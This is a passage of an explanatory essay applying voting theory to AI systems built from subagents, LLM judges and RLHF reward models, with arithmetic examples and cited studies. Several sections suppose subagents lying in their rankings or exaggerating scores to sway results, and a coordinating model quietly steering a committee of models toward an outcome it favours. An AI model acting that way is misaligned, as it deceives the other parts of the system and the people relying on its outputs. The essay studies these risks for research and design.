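A second limit is that voters can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that every rule that picks one winner from three or more possible outcomes without using chance is either a dictatorship or open to such manipulation for some combination of rankings.

The three subagents show how this affects Condorcet methods. Suppose the method has some fixed way of breaking the tie. Whichever option it picks, one subagent ranks that option last, and can get its second choice by moving that choice to the top of its ballot:

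| Winner if all three are honest | Subagent that likes it least | False ranking | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subagent 2 | C, B, A | C |
| B | Subagent 3 | A, C, B | A |
| C | Subagent 1 | B, A, C | B |

The new winner then beats both others by majority vote, so every Condorcet method has to choose it. Hoang cites a 1998 result by Campbell and Kelly that deterministic Condorcet methods can't avoid manipulation, even if they are allowed to pick two winners.

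One solution is random dictatorship, in which the composite draws one subagent at random and adopts its first choice, so no subagent has a reason to lie. According to Hoang, Gibbard showed that this is the only rule that discourages lying, treats all voters equally and all options equally, and respects unanimous choices, provided that the voters rank lotteries by expected utility. But random dictatorship can't reach compromises. A fourth option that all three subagents ranked second would never win, even if they liked it almost as much as their first choices.

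Random dictatorship also fails to stop the money pump if the composite draws a new subagent for every offer. Each trade in the cycle appeals to two of the three subagents, so each offer has a two-thirds chance of acceptance, and a round trip takes 4.5 offers on average. Drawing one subagent once and letting it decide everything would stop the pump, since its preferences contain no cycle, but the other two would lose all influence.

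Dasgupta and Maskin consider voting rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, respect unanimity, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, always produce a winner and give no voter or coalition a reason to lie. If any rule meets all these conditions for a given range of preferences, majority rule is the only one that does. A designer who knows that the subagents' majorities can't cycle therefore has little to gain from a different rule.

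### Larger majorities

A composite could keep voting on pairs but require more than a simple majority for any change. Whether this blocks a cycle depends on the cycle's length. A cycle of *k* steps is impossible if each change needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the subagents. Fewer than 1/*k* would then oppose each step, so the opponents of all *k* steps together would be fewer than the whole group, and some subagent would have to support every step. That subagent's preferences would go in a circle, which the assumption of transitive rankings rules out.

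The threshold can't be any lower. MacIver (2017) points to a group with *k* options and *k* rankings, in which each ranking starts one place later in the same loop. Exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters then support each step around the loop. For the three subagents, *k* = 3, so a rule that requires at least two thirds of the votes doesn't stop their cycle, because every trade in it already gets two votes out of three.

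| Steps in the cycle | Share of votes must exceed | Votes needed with 5 subagents | Votes needed with 100 subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 4 | 67 |
| 4 | 75% | 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 80% | 5 | 81 |
| 10 | 90% | 5 | 91 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 | 100 |

As cycles get longer, the share of votes required to block them approaches 100 percent, so only unanimity blocks cycles of every length. MacIver cites work by Yves Balasko and Hervé Crès on how likely cycles are under supermajority rules when votes are random. Such cycles become rare at high quotas, but that is less reassuring if the agenda setter can design the options.

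A smaller quota may be enough if the voters have similar attitudes. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found that a requirement of 64 percent then avoids the paradoxes that affect supermajority rules in general. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, summarize the result for options represented as points in space. If there are many voters and their ideal points follow a distribution such as a bell curve, no other option can win 64 percent of the vote against the average of those points, so the group keeps the average once it adopts it. With three subagents, though, two votes are 67 percent, so the rule is no stricter than simple majority. It may also fail for a large composite of copies of a few different subagents, because their ideal points would form clusters.

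In a composite of three subagents, only a unanimity rule blocks the cycle, and it gives each subagent a veto. As in Wentworth and Lorell's committees, the composite then keeps whatever it started with. Suppose it holds A, and A later becomes disastrous for subagents 2 and 3 but stays slightly better than the alternatives for subagent 1. Subagent 1 can still block any change. A quota below unanimity can also let a minority block change. With five subagents and a quota of four votes, any two can keep the status quo against the other three.

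### Refusing to go back

A rule against returning to any option the composite has voted to replace would limit the agenda setter to two fees in the cycle among A, B and C, but she could still steer the composite to C or B.

The rule protects less as the list of options gets longer. In Rabinowicz's cycle of a hundred options, the agenda setter could collect ninety-nine fees before the rule blocked the last trade. If she can write new options, she never has to repeat one. The votes that led the subagents from (3, 2) to (−2.6, 8.6) used a new point each time, so the rule would have allowed all of them. It would then have blocked a return to (3, 2), even though all three subagents preferred that point to (−2.6, 8.6).

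A more thorough version would make the composite keep its past judgments consistent. Nehring and colleagues study this kind of procedure, which they call sequential majority voting. The group votes on one proposition at a time, such as "A is better than B", and skips a vote if its earlier answers already settle the matter. It can never contradict itself, but the order of the votes can determine the ranking:

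| First vote | Second vote | Settled without a vote | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | B is better than C | A is better than C | A, B, C |
| B is better than C | C is better than A | B is better than A | B, C, A |
| C is better than A | A is better than B | C is better than B | C, A, B |

Whoever chooses the first two questions can produce any subagent's ranking. Nehring and colleagues show that the order of questions affects the result whenever the majority's answers to the separate questions are inconsistent. For some kinds of decision the inconsistency stays limited, but when a group is ranking options, even a slight inconsistency can spread and leave every comparison undetermined.

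Both versions also prevent the composite from changing its mind even when it has good reason to. If it rejected a plan because a supplier was too expensive and the supplier then cut its prices, the composite would need an exception to reconsider. Whoever decided what counted as a change of circumstances could use that exception to restart the cycle.

### Adding up scores

A composite that never accepts an option with a lower total score avoids cycles. In the three-subagent example, A, B and C all total 3, so the composite refuses any trade with a fee. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the rule uses the strength of the subagents' preferences as well as their rankings.

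The subagents' scales have to stay the same from one vote to the next. Suppose a designer, trying to be fair, rescales each subagent's scores on every ballot so that its favorite option on that ballot gets 1 and its least favorite gets 0. In a vote between two options, each subagent then gives 1 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other. This is the same as majority voting, so the agenda setter could again complete the round trip.

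Even with fixed scales, subagents can gain by exaggerating. Gershkov and colleagues discuss this for groups that adopt the average of their members' ideal points, which minimizes the sum of squared distances to those points. They credit the observation to Francis Galton (1907). Suppose three subagents want values of 0, 6 and 3 for some feature of a plan. If they report honestly, the average is 3. If the subagent that wants 6 claims to want 15, the average becomes 6. The others could then exaggerate too.

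Capping the scores would limit exaggeration but not remove the incentive for it. A designer who can read the subagents' values directly avoids the problem, as does one who successfully trains them to report honestly. Galton's remedy was to replace the average with the median. In the example, the median is 3 whether subagent 2 asks for 6 or 15.

### One feature at a time

Medians also offer a possible way around McKelvey's theorem. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considered a group that votes on one feature of a policy at a time. Each vote is then about positions on a line, where Black's theorem guarantees a stable result at the median.

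For subagents with ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), the median first coordinate is 3 and the median second coordinate is 0, so the composite settles at (3, 0). Subagents 2 and 3 would both prefer (4, 0.5), but nobody can propose it because it changes both features at once. Each successful vote brings one feature closer to its median, so the composite can never return to a position it has left.

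The result depends on which features the composite votes on. Suppose someone redefines them so that the composite votes first on the sum of the two coordinates, then on the first coordinate minus the second. The subagents' ideal sums are 0, 6 and 8, with a median of 6. Their ideal differences are 0, 6 and −2, with a median of 0. The composite now settles at (3, 3).

| Features put to a vote | Outcome | Distance from subagent 1 | Distance from subagent 2 | Distance from subagent 3 |
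|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two coordinates | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Their sum and difference | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2.00 |

Subagent 3 would benefit from defining the features. Gershkov and colleagues note that someone could choose them to serve an agenda setter or a coalition of voters. The United States Congress similarly changed what it voted on in 1974. It had been voting on spending requests one by one, with the total being whatever they added up to, but a new law required it to set the total first. Gershkov and colleagues mainly want to choose features that benefit everyone. If there are many voters and their ideal points follow a suitable distribution, voting on the sum and the difference achieves at least 88 percent of the best possible result by their measure.

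The yolk limits how far an agenda setter can move the outcome by redefining the features. In two dimensions, the outcome is where two median lines cross at a right angle. Each line passes within the yolk's radius *r* of the yolk's center, so by Pythagoras's theorem the crossing point is at most √2 × *r* from the center. For these three subagents, that is about 2.4 units. The agenda setter who wanted (7, 3), which is 4.2 units from the center, could not get it this way.

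Gershkov and colleagues point out that with three or more features, voting feature by feature can also produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose a composite compares plans by cost, time and risk, and its subagents' ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each feature is 0, so the composite settles at (0, 0, 0), which is one unit from every ideal point. All three subagents would prefer (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is about 0.82 units from every ideal point.

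The method also assumes that a subagent's preference on one feature doesn't depend on the other features. In the flying club, members' preferences about the number and type of aircraft did depend on each other, and the chair could change the result by choosing which question came first.

### Sharing the right to propose

A designer can change who makes proposals instead of how subagents vote. Gersbach and Valkanova found that random proposers lead a group to the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked. The three subagents have no Condorcet winner, so random proposals keep the composite switching between options. If a random challenger faces the current option in each round, the challenger wins half the time, and the composite completes the cycle once every six rounds on average.

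Airiau and Endriss, in *Iterated Majority Voting*, describe this kind of process as a random walk. Its long-run winners don't depend on where it starts, whereas someone who sets a fixed order can manipulate the result. In the example, the composite spends a third of its time at each option. If switching plans is expensive, it loses money even though nobody is steering or exploiting it.

Choosing proposers at random would take away an outsider's control over the order of trades, but she could still collect fees if the subagents were free to take up her offers. Suppose she keeps all three trades in the cycle open, and in each round the composite draws a subagent at random to propose one or pass. Two of the three subagents would want the next trade, and the same two would vote for it.

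The timing of the draw also matters. In a standard bargaining model by David Baron and John Ferejohn, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a fixed sum. If a majority rejects the proposal, the group draws another proposer. With three very patient members, the first proposer keeps about two thirds, because each of the others expects a third from the next round and the proposer has to win over only one of them.

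*Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) shows that the first proposer takes everything if the members know who will propose next. Suppose every proposer can be sure of at least half the sum. A member who is proposing neither now nor next can then expect at most half in the next round. If waiting a round reduces the value of money by a tenth, that member will accept 45 percent now, which leaves the current proposer with 55 percent. Every proposer can therefore be sure of 55 percent, and repeating the calculation raises this share further until the proposer keeps the whole sum.

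A fixed rotation would therefore be a poor choice for a composite of three subagents, and so would a published schedule of random draws or a random number generator whose output the subagents can predict. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that people usually value transparency as a protection against corruption, and that hiding the schedule gives up some of it. Requiring unanimity also removes the effect, because the proposer then has to satisfy everyone.

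*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025) describes a rule under which members who make a proposal give up their vote. If only one member wants to propose, the group adopts that member's proposal. If two or more do, the group draws two of their proposals at random, and the members who did not propose vote between them. For an odd number of members with ideal points on a line, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes and the group adopts that member's ideal point.

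An even number of members can produce worse results. With four members at −4, −3, 3 and 4, the two at the ends may both propose, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. Gersbach suggests adding a machine that votes whenever the number is even. His results don't cover groups whose majorities cycle.

### The rules compared

The table compares how the rules work for three subagents that vote sincerely. The first eight rows use the cycle among A, B and C, starting from A, and the last row uses the ideal points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5).

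| Rule | Can an outsider sell a full round trip? | Can an agenda setter steer? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority on pairs | Yes, for three fees | Yes, to any option | Exposure to both |
| Borda count on the full list | No | Yes, by adding or removing options | Needs a complete list and rewards false rankings |
| Condorcet method on the full list | No | Yes, by removing options | Needs a complete list and rewards false rankings |
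| Maximal lottery on the full list | No | Yes, by removing options | Needs a complete list and leaves the choice to chance |
| Unanimity | No | Only by choosing the starting option | Any subagent can protect a bad status quo |
| No return to replaced options | No, but she can collect two fees | Yes, to any option | Can't reconsider when circumstances change |
| Sum of scores on fixed scales | No | Not by ordering the votes | Needs comparable scales and honest reports |
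| Random proposers | Yes, if any subagent can take up her offers | No one controls the order | Never settles |
| One feature at a time | No | Yes, within limits, by defining the features | Can settle on a plan that all of them dislike |

### Betting, bidding and voting inside one agent

A composite might not use the same rule for everything. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has sketched a toy model of a rational agent made up of many internal traders, which interact in three ways:

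- They bet on the agent's future sensory experiences in a prediction market.
- They bid in an auction to control the agent's actions for a fixed number of steps.
- They pay to vote on which actions earn rewards and which states of the world have value.

Traders earn money through accurate predictions and actions that lead to rewards or increase the agent's expected value. They spend it on bids, votes and computation. Traders that do similar calculations can save money by merging. Ngo calls the model messy and hacky, and says he doesn't yet know how best to combine the votes into rewards.

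The agenda setter's power would depend largely on that missing step. If the traders voted on pairs of goals, with votes proportional to their spending, cycles could return unless one trader could outspend all the others together. If their votes instead gave every state a score, the agent would be adding up values, and no agenda could lead it through a cycle while the scores stayed fixed.

Ngo suggests that buying influence should have diminishing returns and mentions quadratic voting as a possibility. Under quadratic voting, the price is the square of the number of votes bought, so 2 votes cost 4 and 3 votes cost 9. A trader that cares twice as much about a result then has reason to buy about twice as many votes.

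Suppose three equally rich traders have the subagents' preferences, and an outsider offers to replace A with C for a fee of 0.3. Traders 2 and 3 each gain 0.9, and trader 1 loses 2.1. If they buy votes in proportion to these amounts, the trade fails by 2.1 to 1.8, although a simple majority vote would have approved it.

This protection weakens when wealth shifts between elections. A trader that has just made money from its predictions can afford more votes, so the agent may give up A in one election and want it back in a later one. Anyone who can influence the agent's experiences can influence which predictions make money, and so which traders have the money to vote.

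The auction would also let traders buy a form of agenda power. A trader that controls the agent's actions can influence which situations the agent faces next, and so which options come up for a vote. To move the agent from A to B, it could first bring about a situation in which C was the only alternative to A, and then one in which B was the only alternative to C. To prevent this, the model would need a rule about which options the controlling trader must leave open, or a vote that covers more options than that trader presents.

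## Whether today's AI systems vote in ways that expose them

An agenda setter can exploit a majority cycle only if the composite votes on a few options at a time. Many AI systems combine several models, several runs of one model or the judgments of many people. Most use one of these methods:

- **A single vote.** Each part names an answer or ranks the whole list once, and the system adopts the answer with the most support.
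- **Scores.** Each part gives every option a number, such as a rating or a probability, and the system adds or averages the numbers.
- **Pairwise comparisons.** The parts compare two options at a time, and the system keeps the winner or builds a ranking from the results.

A single vote has no series of pairwise choices for an outsider to exploit. Pairwise comparisons can produce a cycle, but scores can't as long as each option keeps the same score throughout.

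### One vote over all the answers

When a panel of language models answers a question separately and then decides by majority, it votes only once. The models often write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and a coordinating program counts them.

The program has to decide which answers count as the same, which gives it some of an agenda setter's power. Suppose seven models propose ways to fix a piece of software. Three propose patching it and four propose rewriting it, but the four split evenly between two designs. Rewriting wins by four votes to three if the program counts both designs as one answer, but patching wins with three votes against two and two if it counts them separately. How the program groups answers hardly matters when the answer is a number, but it could decide a choice between plans.

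A single model can also rank a whole list at once. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o rank six or seven responses to the same question. On MT-Bench, a set of questions with human judgments, its rankings agreed with the human preference in about 87 percent of pairs, compared with about 84 percent when it scored each response separately on a nine-point scale.

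GPT-4o tended to slightly favor responses that came earlier in the prompt. Asking directly for a ranked list produced more of this bias than asking for pairwise comparisons first. Whoever orders the responses may therefore have a slight influence on the result even when there is only one vote.

### Adding log-probabilities

The neural network model by Lee and colleagues uses scores. Its composite combines the subagents' probabilities by log-pooling, which means adding their logarithms:

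log *P*(*x*) = *w*₁ log *P*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ log *P*₂(*x*) + … − log *Z*

Here *P*₁(*x*) is the probability that subagent 1 gives to outcome *x*, and *w*₁ is that subagent's weight. The weights add up to 1, and *Z* is a constant that makes the composite's probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each of the three subagents gives its first choice a probability of 0.6, its second choice 0.3 and its third choice 0.1:

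| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Subagent 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Subagent 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Composite, with equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Majority votes on pairs of these options produce a cycle, but the pool gives all three the same probability. If subagent 1 changed its probabilities for A, B and C to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pool would give A 0.36, C 0.34 and B 0.30. That ranking is consistent, although it puts A above C when two of the three subagents prefer C to A.

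Log-pooling also gives the same result when the composite considers only two options. With equal weights, the composite prefers A to B if the subagents' odds of A against B multiply to more than 1. In the table, the odds are 2, 1/6 and 3, which multiply to 1, so A and B tie.

Averaging the probabilities themselves is less reliable. On the full list, A, B and C again tie at one third each. But if only A and B are offered, and each subagent rescales its two probabilities to add up to 1, the three subagents give A probabilities of 0.67, 0.14 and 0.75, for an average of 0.52. The composite therefore prefers A to B, and by the same arithmetic it prefers B to C and C to A. A panel that averages its members' probabilities can thus produce a cycle when options are offered in pairs.

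A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the logits determine each token's probability. If the network's parts behave like the subagents in Lee and colleagues' model, they add to the logits instead of voting on pairs of tokens. The network then ranks the possible next tokens without cycles for any one prompt.

Describing a network this way doesn't prove that it contains such parts, because for almost any choice of one subagent, we can work out a second that makes the pool match the network's output. The consistency also holds only within a single prompt. A model that compares A with B in one prompt and B with C in another computes new logits each time, so its answers may be inconsistent with each other.

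### Language models that judge in circles

Developers often use one language model to judge the responses of others, and researchers have measured how often these judges contradict themselves. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on AlpacaEval, which measures how well models follow instructions. The judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the results. They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences among the three responses were not transitive:

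| Models whose responses the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| One clearly best, the other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| One clearly worst, the other two close | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce cycles in a quarter of its triplets, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than guessing. On more than 96 percent of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the responses.

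GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, but its preferences sometimes formed a cycle even when the order of the responses made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that its criteria for comparing responses can produce cycles when the responses are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its sensitivity to order but increased the number of cycles.

These cycles occur within a single voter's preferences rather than in a majority vote. They matter to a composite because the theory assumes that each subagent has a transitive ranking, and a subagent built from such a model may not have one. An outsider could then lead that subagent around a cycle without any other voters. A panel of identical copies that always gave identical answers would have the same weakness.

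#### How the judging method changes the result

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using a judge on the same MT-Bench responses. The table gives the share of triplets with intransitive preferences when the judge didn't explain its reasoning first:

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response separately and compare the average scores | 0% | 0% |
| Score each response separately and compare the chances of scoring higher | 0.2% | 0.0% |
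| Compare pairs and average the judge's probabilities over both orders | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Compare pairs and combine the most likely verdict from each order | 2.2% | 21.8% |

A judge that scores each response separately can still produce a cycle if responses are compared in pairs by which is more likely to score higher. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give the first response 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first then has a 5 in 9 chance of outscoring the second, the second has the same chance against the third, and the third has the same chance against the first. Ranking by average score can't produce a cycle, because each response has only one average, which here is 5 for all three.

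The rates in the last two rows may overstate how often full cycles occur, because Wang and colleagues also count triplets in which a tie breaks the chain. When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, combining the two verdicts produces a tie. Such ties probably explain much of the 21.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Scoring each response separately avoids cycles, but it can make a strong judge less accurate. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known, GPT-4o chose correctly 90.5 percent of the time when it compared pairs and 88.0 percent when it scored. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when it scored, at 79.3 percent, than when it compared pairs, at 74.2 percent.

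#### A much higher figure

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-transitivity rate of 67.96 percent for Qwen2.5-Max, a more recent model than GPT-4-Turbo. This figure is the share of responses that belong to some cyclic group, so it isn't comparable with a share of triplets. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, only 5 of the 35 possible triplets contain a cycle, but all seven responses belong to one cyclic group. Ties can also connect responses into a group.

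Yu and colleagues tried to make judges more consistent by cleaning their training data. Within each cyclic group, they ranked the responses by number of wins and removed comparisons that disagreed with the ranking, which left about 80 percent of the data. For judges based on a smaller Qwen model, training on the cleaned data instead of the original lowered the rate from 64.28 to 50.50 percent, but raised agreement with human judges by only 0.6 percentage points.

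All the judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent. In the comparisons by Xu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the stronger judge was also more consistent.

#### Choosing the opponent

AlpacaEval normally ranks models by how often their responses beat those of one fixed opponent, GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings of 20 models by using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20 percent of the models had the same rank in every list. An average of 61 percent had the same rank in a given pair of lists.

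The choice of opponent gives the benchmark's designer some control over the ranking, even without a majority cycle. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and averaged its preferences over all the instructions, no cycle remained among the 20 models. But the size of a win still depended on the opponent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, yet it beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time, while GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time.

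Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament in which every model faces every other, so nobody has to choose the opponents. A statistical model then turns the results into one score per model. This method brought the ranking slightly closer to one based on human votes. They also designed a smaller tournament in which a program decides which comparisons take place, matching each new model with opponents of similar strength. On a list of 20 models, a new model needs only about five opponents.

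### Cycles in human feedback

Language models also learn from many people's pairwise judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two responses to a prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, scores for responses can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. If there is no cycle, the preferences rank the responses, and numbering them from worst to best gives suitable scores. In a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, each response would need a higher score than itself, which is impossible.

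They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, three people each rank the responses at random, and any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three. The chance that none of these groups contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or about 56 percent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44 percent. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7 percent. The true chances are higher because cycles can also occur among responses from different groups.

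#### What the theorem assumes

The result also holds under the Luce model, where some rankings can be more likely than others. In this model, each response has a weight. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then keeps picking from the remaining responses in the same way until the ranking is complete. Everyone draws a strict ranking independently, using the same weights. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are.

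The limits on the weights matter because they prevent any response from standing out as the list of rivals grows. Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and every other response has a weight of 1. Among 11 responses, the favorite has a 50 percent chance of being a given person's first choice. Among 1,001 responses, its chance is about 1 percent. Without those limits, some responses could be so much better than others that nearly everyone agreed on the ranking, and cycles could remain rare.

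This theorem is about random rankings, not real feedback. Voters in elections agree far more than random rankings do, and majority cycles among them are rare. People probably agree even more often when they compare a correct answer with a wrong one, but they may disagree on prompts that ask for an opinion.

A list of responses that contains a cycle can still have a best response, one that beats every other by majority vote. Liu and colleagues separately estimate the chance that such a response, called a Condorcet winner, exists. With three people and a large number of responses, *n*, the chance falls at a rate close to 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many responses means about a tenth of the chance. With many people, the rate approaches 1/*n*.

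### What a single score hides

A reward model gives every response a score even if the majority's preferences cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the usual training method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, ranks responses by their Borda scores when it has unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores. A response's Borda score here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

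Under the three subagents' preferences, options A, B and C have the same Borda score if each option is equally likely to be compared with either of the others. The reward model therefore gives them equal rewards and predicts that people will split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one each time. A developer who saw only the rewards could not tell this group from one that was indifferent between the options.

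The scores also depend on which responses the developer collects for comparison. Suppose a response that meets a copy of itself counts as half a win:

| Responses used as rivals | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C half the time, A and B a quarter each | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.500 |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.542 |
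| B half the time, A and C a quarter each | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.458 |

Someone who wants B to win can add more responses like C, because B beats C. Nobody has to lie or arrange the votes in a particular order. B could also gain this advantage by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many variants of the same answer, so the number of variants may reflect how developers sampled the responses more than what people prefer.

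According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote. The reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the three-subagent cycle, each option wins once, so they tie again.

#### Training toward a lottery

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train one model to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another, rather than to give each response a single score. They then train a language model to produce responses that do as well as possible against any rival strategy. If training aims to maximize the average winning margin, and nothing ties the model to its earlier behavior, the result is a maximal lottery.

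Condorcet's sixty voters show how the two approaches differ. They preferred A to B by 33 votes to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes won against the other two options | 58 | 69 | 53 |
| Share of responses after full training on a single reward | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of responses after training toward a maximal lottery | 60% | 25% | 15% |

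The reward model scores B highest because B wins the most votes overall. The lottery picks A most often, partly because A beats B. No option beats the lottery on average. For example, A beats B by 6 votes and loses to C by 10. Since the lottery picks B 25 percent of the time and C 15 percent, A's average gain and average loss against the lottery are both 1.5 votes, so they cancel out.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning settles on a single response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, it divides its output among at least three responses. In practice, developers penalize both kinds of model for moving too far from their earlier behavior, so neither reaches these extremes.

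A model trained with either approach doesn't hold a series of votes when it answers a user, so the user can't exploit the cycle through a chain of trades. But the preference model used in Nash learning still contains the cycle. If a developer later used that preference model to decide whether each proposed revision was better than the current version, someone could submit a series of revisions that it would approve one by one, ending with the original version.

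### Whether language models vote strategically

How well subagents could protect themselves depends partly on whether they can foresee what their votes will lead to. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for a simpler skill, finding a false ballot that improves the result of one election. The model receives its own preferences, everyone else's ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast and checks whether the model found one that helped. For example, Subagent 2's false ranking C, B, A helps it by changing the winner from A to C when ties go to A.

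The benchmark has 600 elections under five voting rules. Each of four language models would face every election with four prompts, for a total of 9,600 responses. The prompts encourage the model to be sincere, strategic or civic-minded, or to answer as an expert. The scoring distinguishes a model that finds the best false ballot from one that lies without benefit or tries to manipulate an election when no false ballot would help.

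Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baselines for judging future results but no results from language models, so their benchmark doesn't yet show whether such models vote strategically. An earlier study they cite suggests that this may depend on the voting rule. It trained more than 100,000 neural networks of other kinds to vote with limited information, and they learned to manipulate the Borda count more easily than instant-runoff voting.

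Good results on this benchmark would not show that a model could resist an agenda setter. The model sees all the other ballots and votes only once, while a subagent facing a series of votes has to predict ballots that the others haven't cast yet. A model that failed even with complete information would probably struggle with the harder task.

Prompt wording could also matter for composites. If changing the wording makes a model vote sincerely, whoever writes the subagents' instructions can decide whether they look ahead to later votes. In the paid round trip, whether the composite was protected depended on which subagent voted sincerely.

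### Who chooses the options and the order

Someone has a form of agenda power in all these designs, but only a series of pairwise votes lets them lead the system in a circle:

| Design | Who chooses the options | Who chooses the order | Can a series of votes go in a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that votes once on an answer | The models, and the program that groups their answers | No one | No |
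| One model that ranks a full list | Whoever collects the responses | Whoever writes the prompt | No |
| Reward model trained on human feedback | The developer who collects the responses | No one | No |
| Training toward a maximal lottery | The developer | No one | No, but the result may be a mixture |
| Judge with a fixed opponent | The benchmark's designer | No one | No |
| Round-robin tournament | Whoever admits the contestants | No one | No, because one set of scores decides the ranking |
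| Committee that votes on each change to a plan | Whoever can submit changes | The same person or program | Yes |

A small change in how a composite works could expose it to manipulation by an agenda setter. A panel that votes once on a plan gives the agenda setter little to exploit. If the panel also votes on every proposed improvement to the winning plan, it has the same structure as the composites in McKelvey's theorem.

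Three parties might control the proposals in such a committee. A coordinating model might write them and pass them to the other models. If it favored one outcome, it could steer the committee there even without the power to overrule the committee's votes. A user might request changes, but a user who also pays the system's bills would have no reason to charge it for a series of changes that returns it to where it started. An outside party, such as a supplier negotiating with the system, could have both a reason to collect repeated fees and the opportunity to make the offers.

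A designer could separate these roles, for example by having the coordinating model choose which proposals to consider and a fixed program compare all of them at once. The coordinator would then have no voting order to manipulate, although it could still leave proposals out.

### Testing a committee of models

None of these studies puts an agenda setter in charge of a committee of language models. An experiment that did could start with three models that share a budget, each told to follow a different ranking: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Researchers would first ask each model to choose between every pair of options, presenting each pair in both orders. They would exclude any model whose answers formed a cycle or changed with the order of the options, so that any remaining cycle would come from the majority vote.

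A fourth model would set the agenda. It would try to collect as many fees as possible in some trials and to reach a particular option in others. The researchers could vary whether this model had to announce the agenda in advance, whether the voters were told when voting would end, and whether they could see a record of earlier decisions.

A simple agenda would show whether the voters looked ahead. If A faces B and the winner faces C, sincere voters end up with C and sophisticated voters with B. The clearest evidence would be the first vote of the model that ranks the options A, B, C, which should vote for A if it is sincere and for B if it expects A to lose to C.

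A test with real-time proposals would measure exposure to a money pump instead. With three rounds and a known deadline, the theory predicts that the committee will pay for the full round trip whether its members all vote sincerely or all look ahead. A committee that refused might have made an agreement, remembered what it already owned, or failed to follow its instructions. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by allowing discussion in only some trials and removing the record of past votes in others.

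The experiment would also need a group without a cycle. Changing the third model's ranking to C, B, A would remove the cycle, and B should then win whatever the order of the votes. If sincere voters still chose the agenda setter's preferred A or C, the agenda setter must have persuaded them or they must have made mistakes.

Assigned rankings would not show how often cycles arise in ordinary use. In a further test, the models could evaluate real project plans by cost, speed and risk, without instructions about which plan to prefer. The researchers could count the cycles among a fixed set of plans, then let the agenda setter write new plans and test them on a copy of the committee. This would also measure how many proposals the agenda setter needs to reach a distant plan, which McKelvey's theorem does not give.
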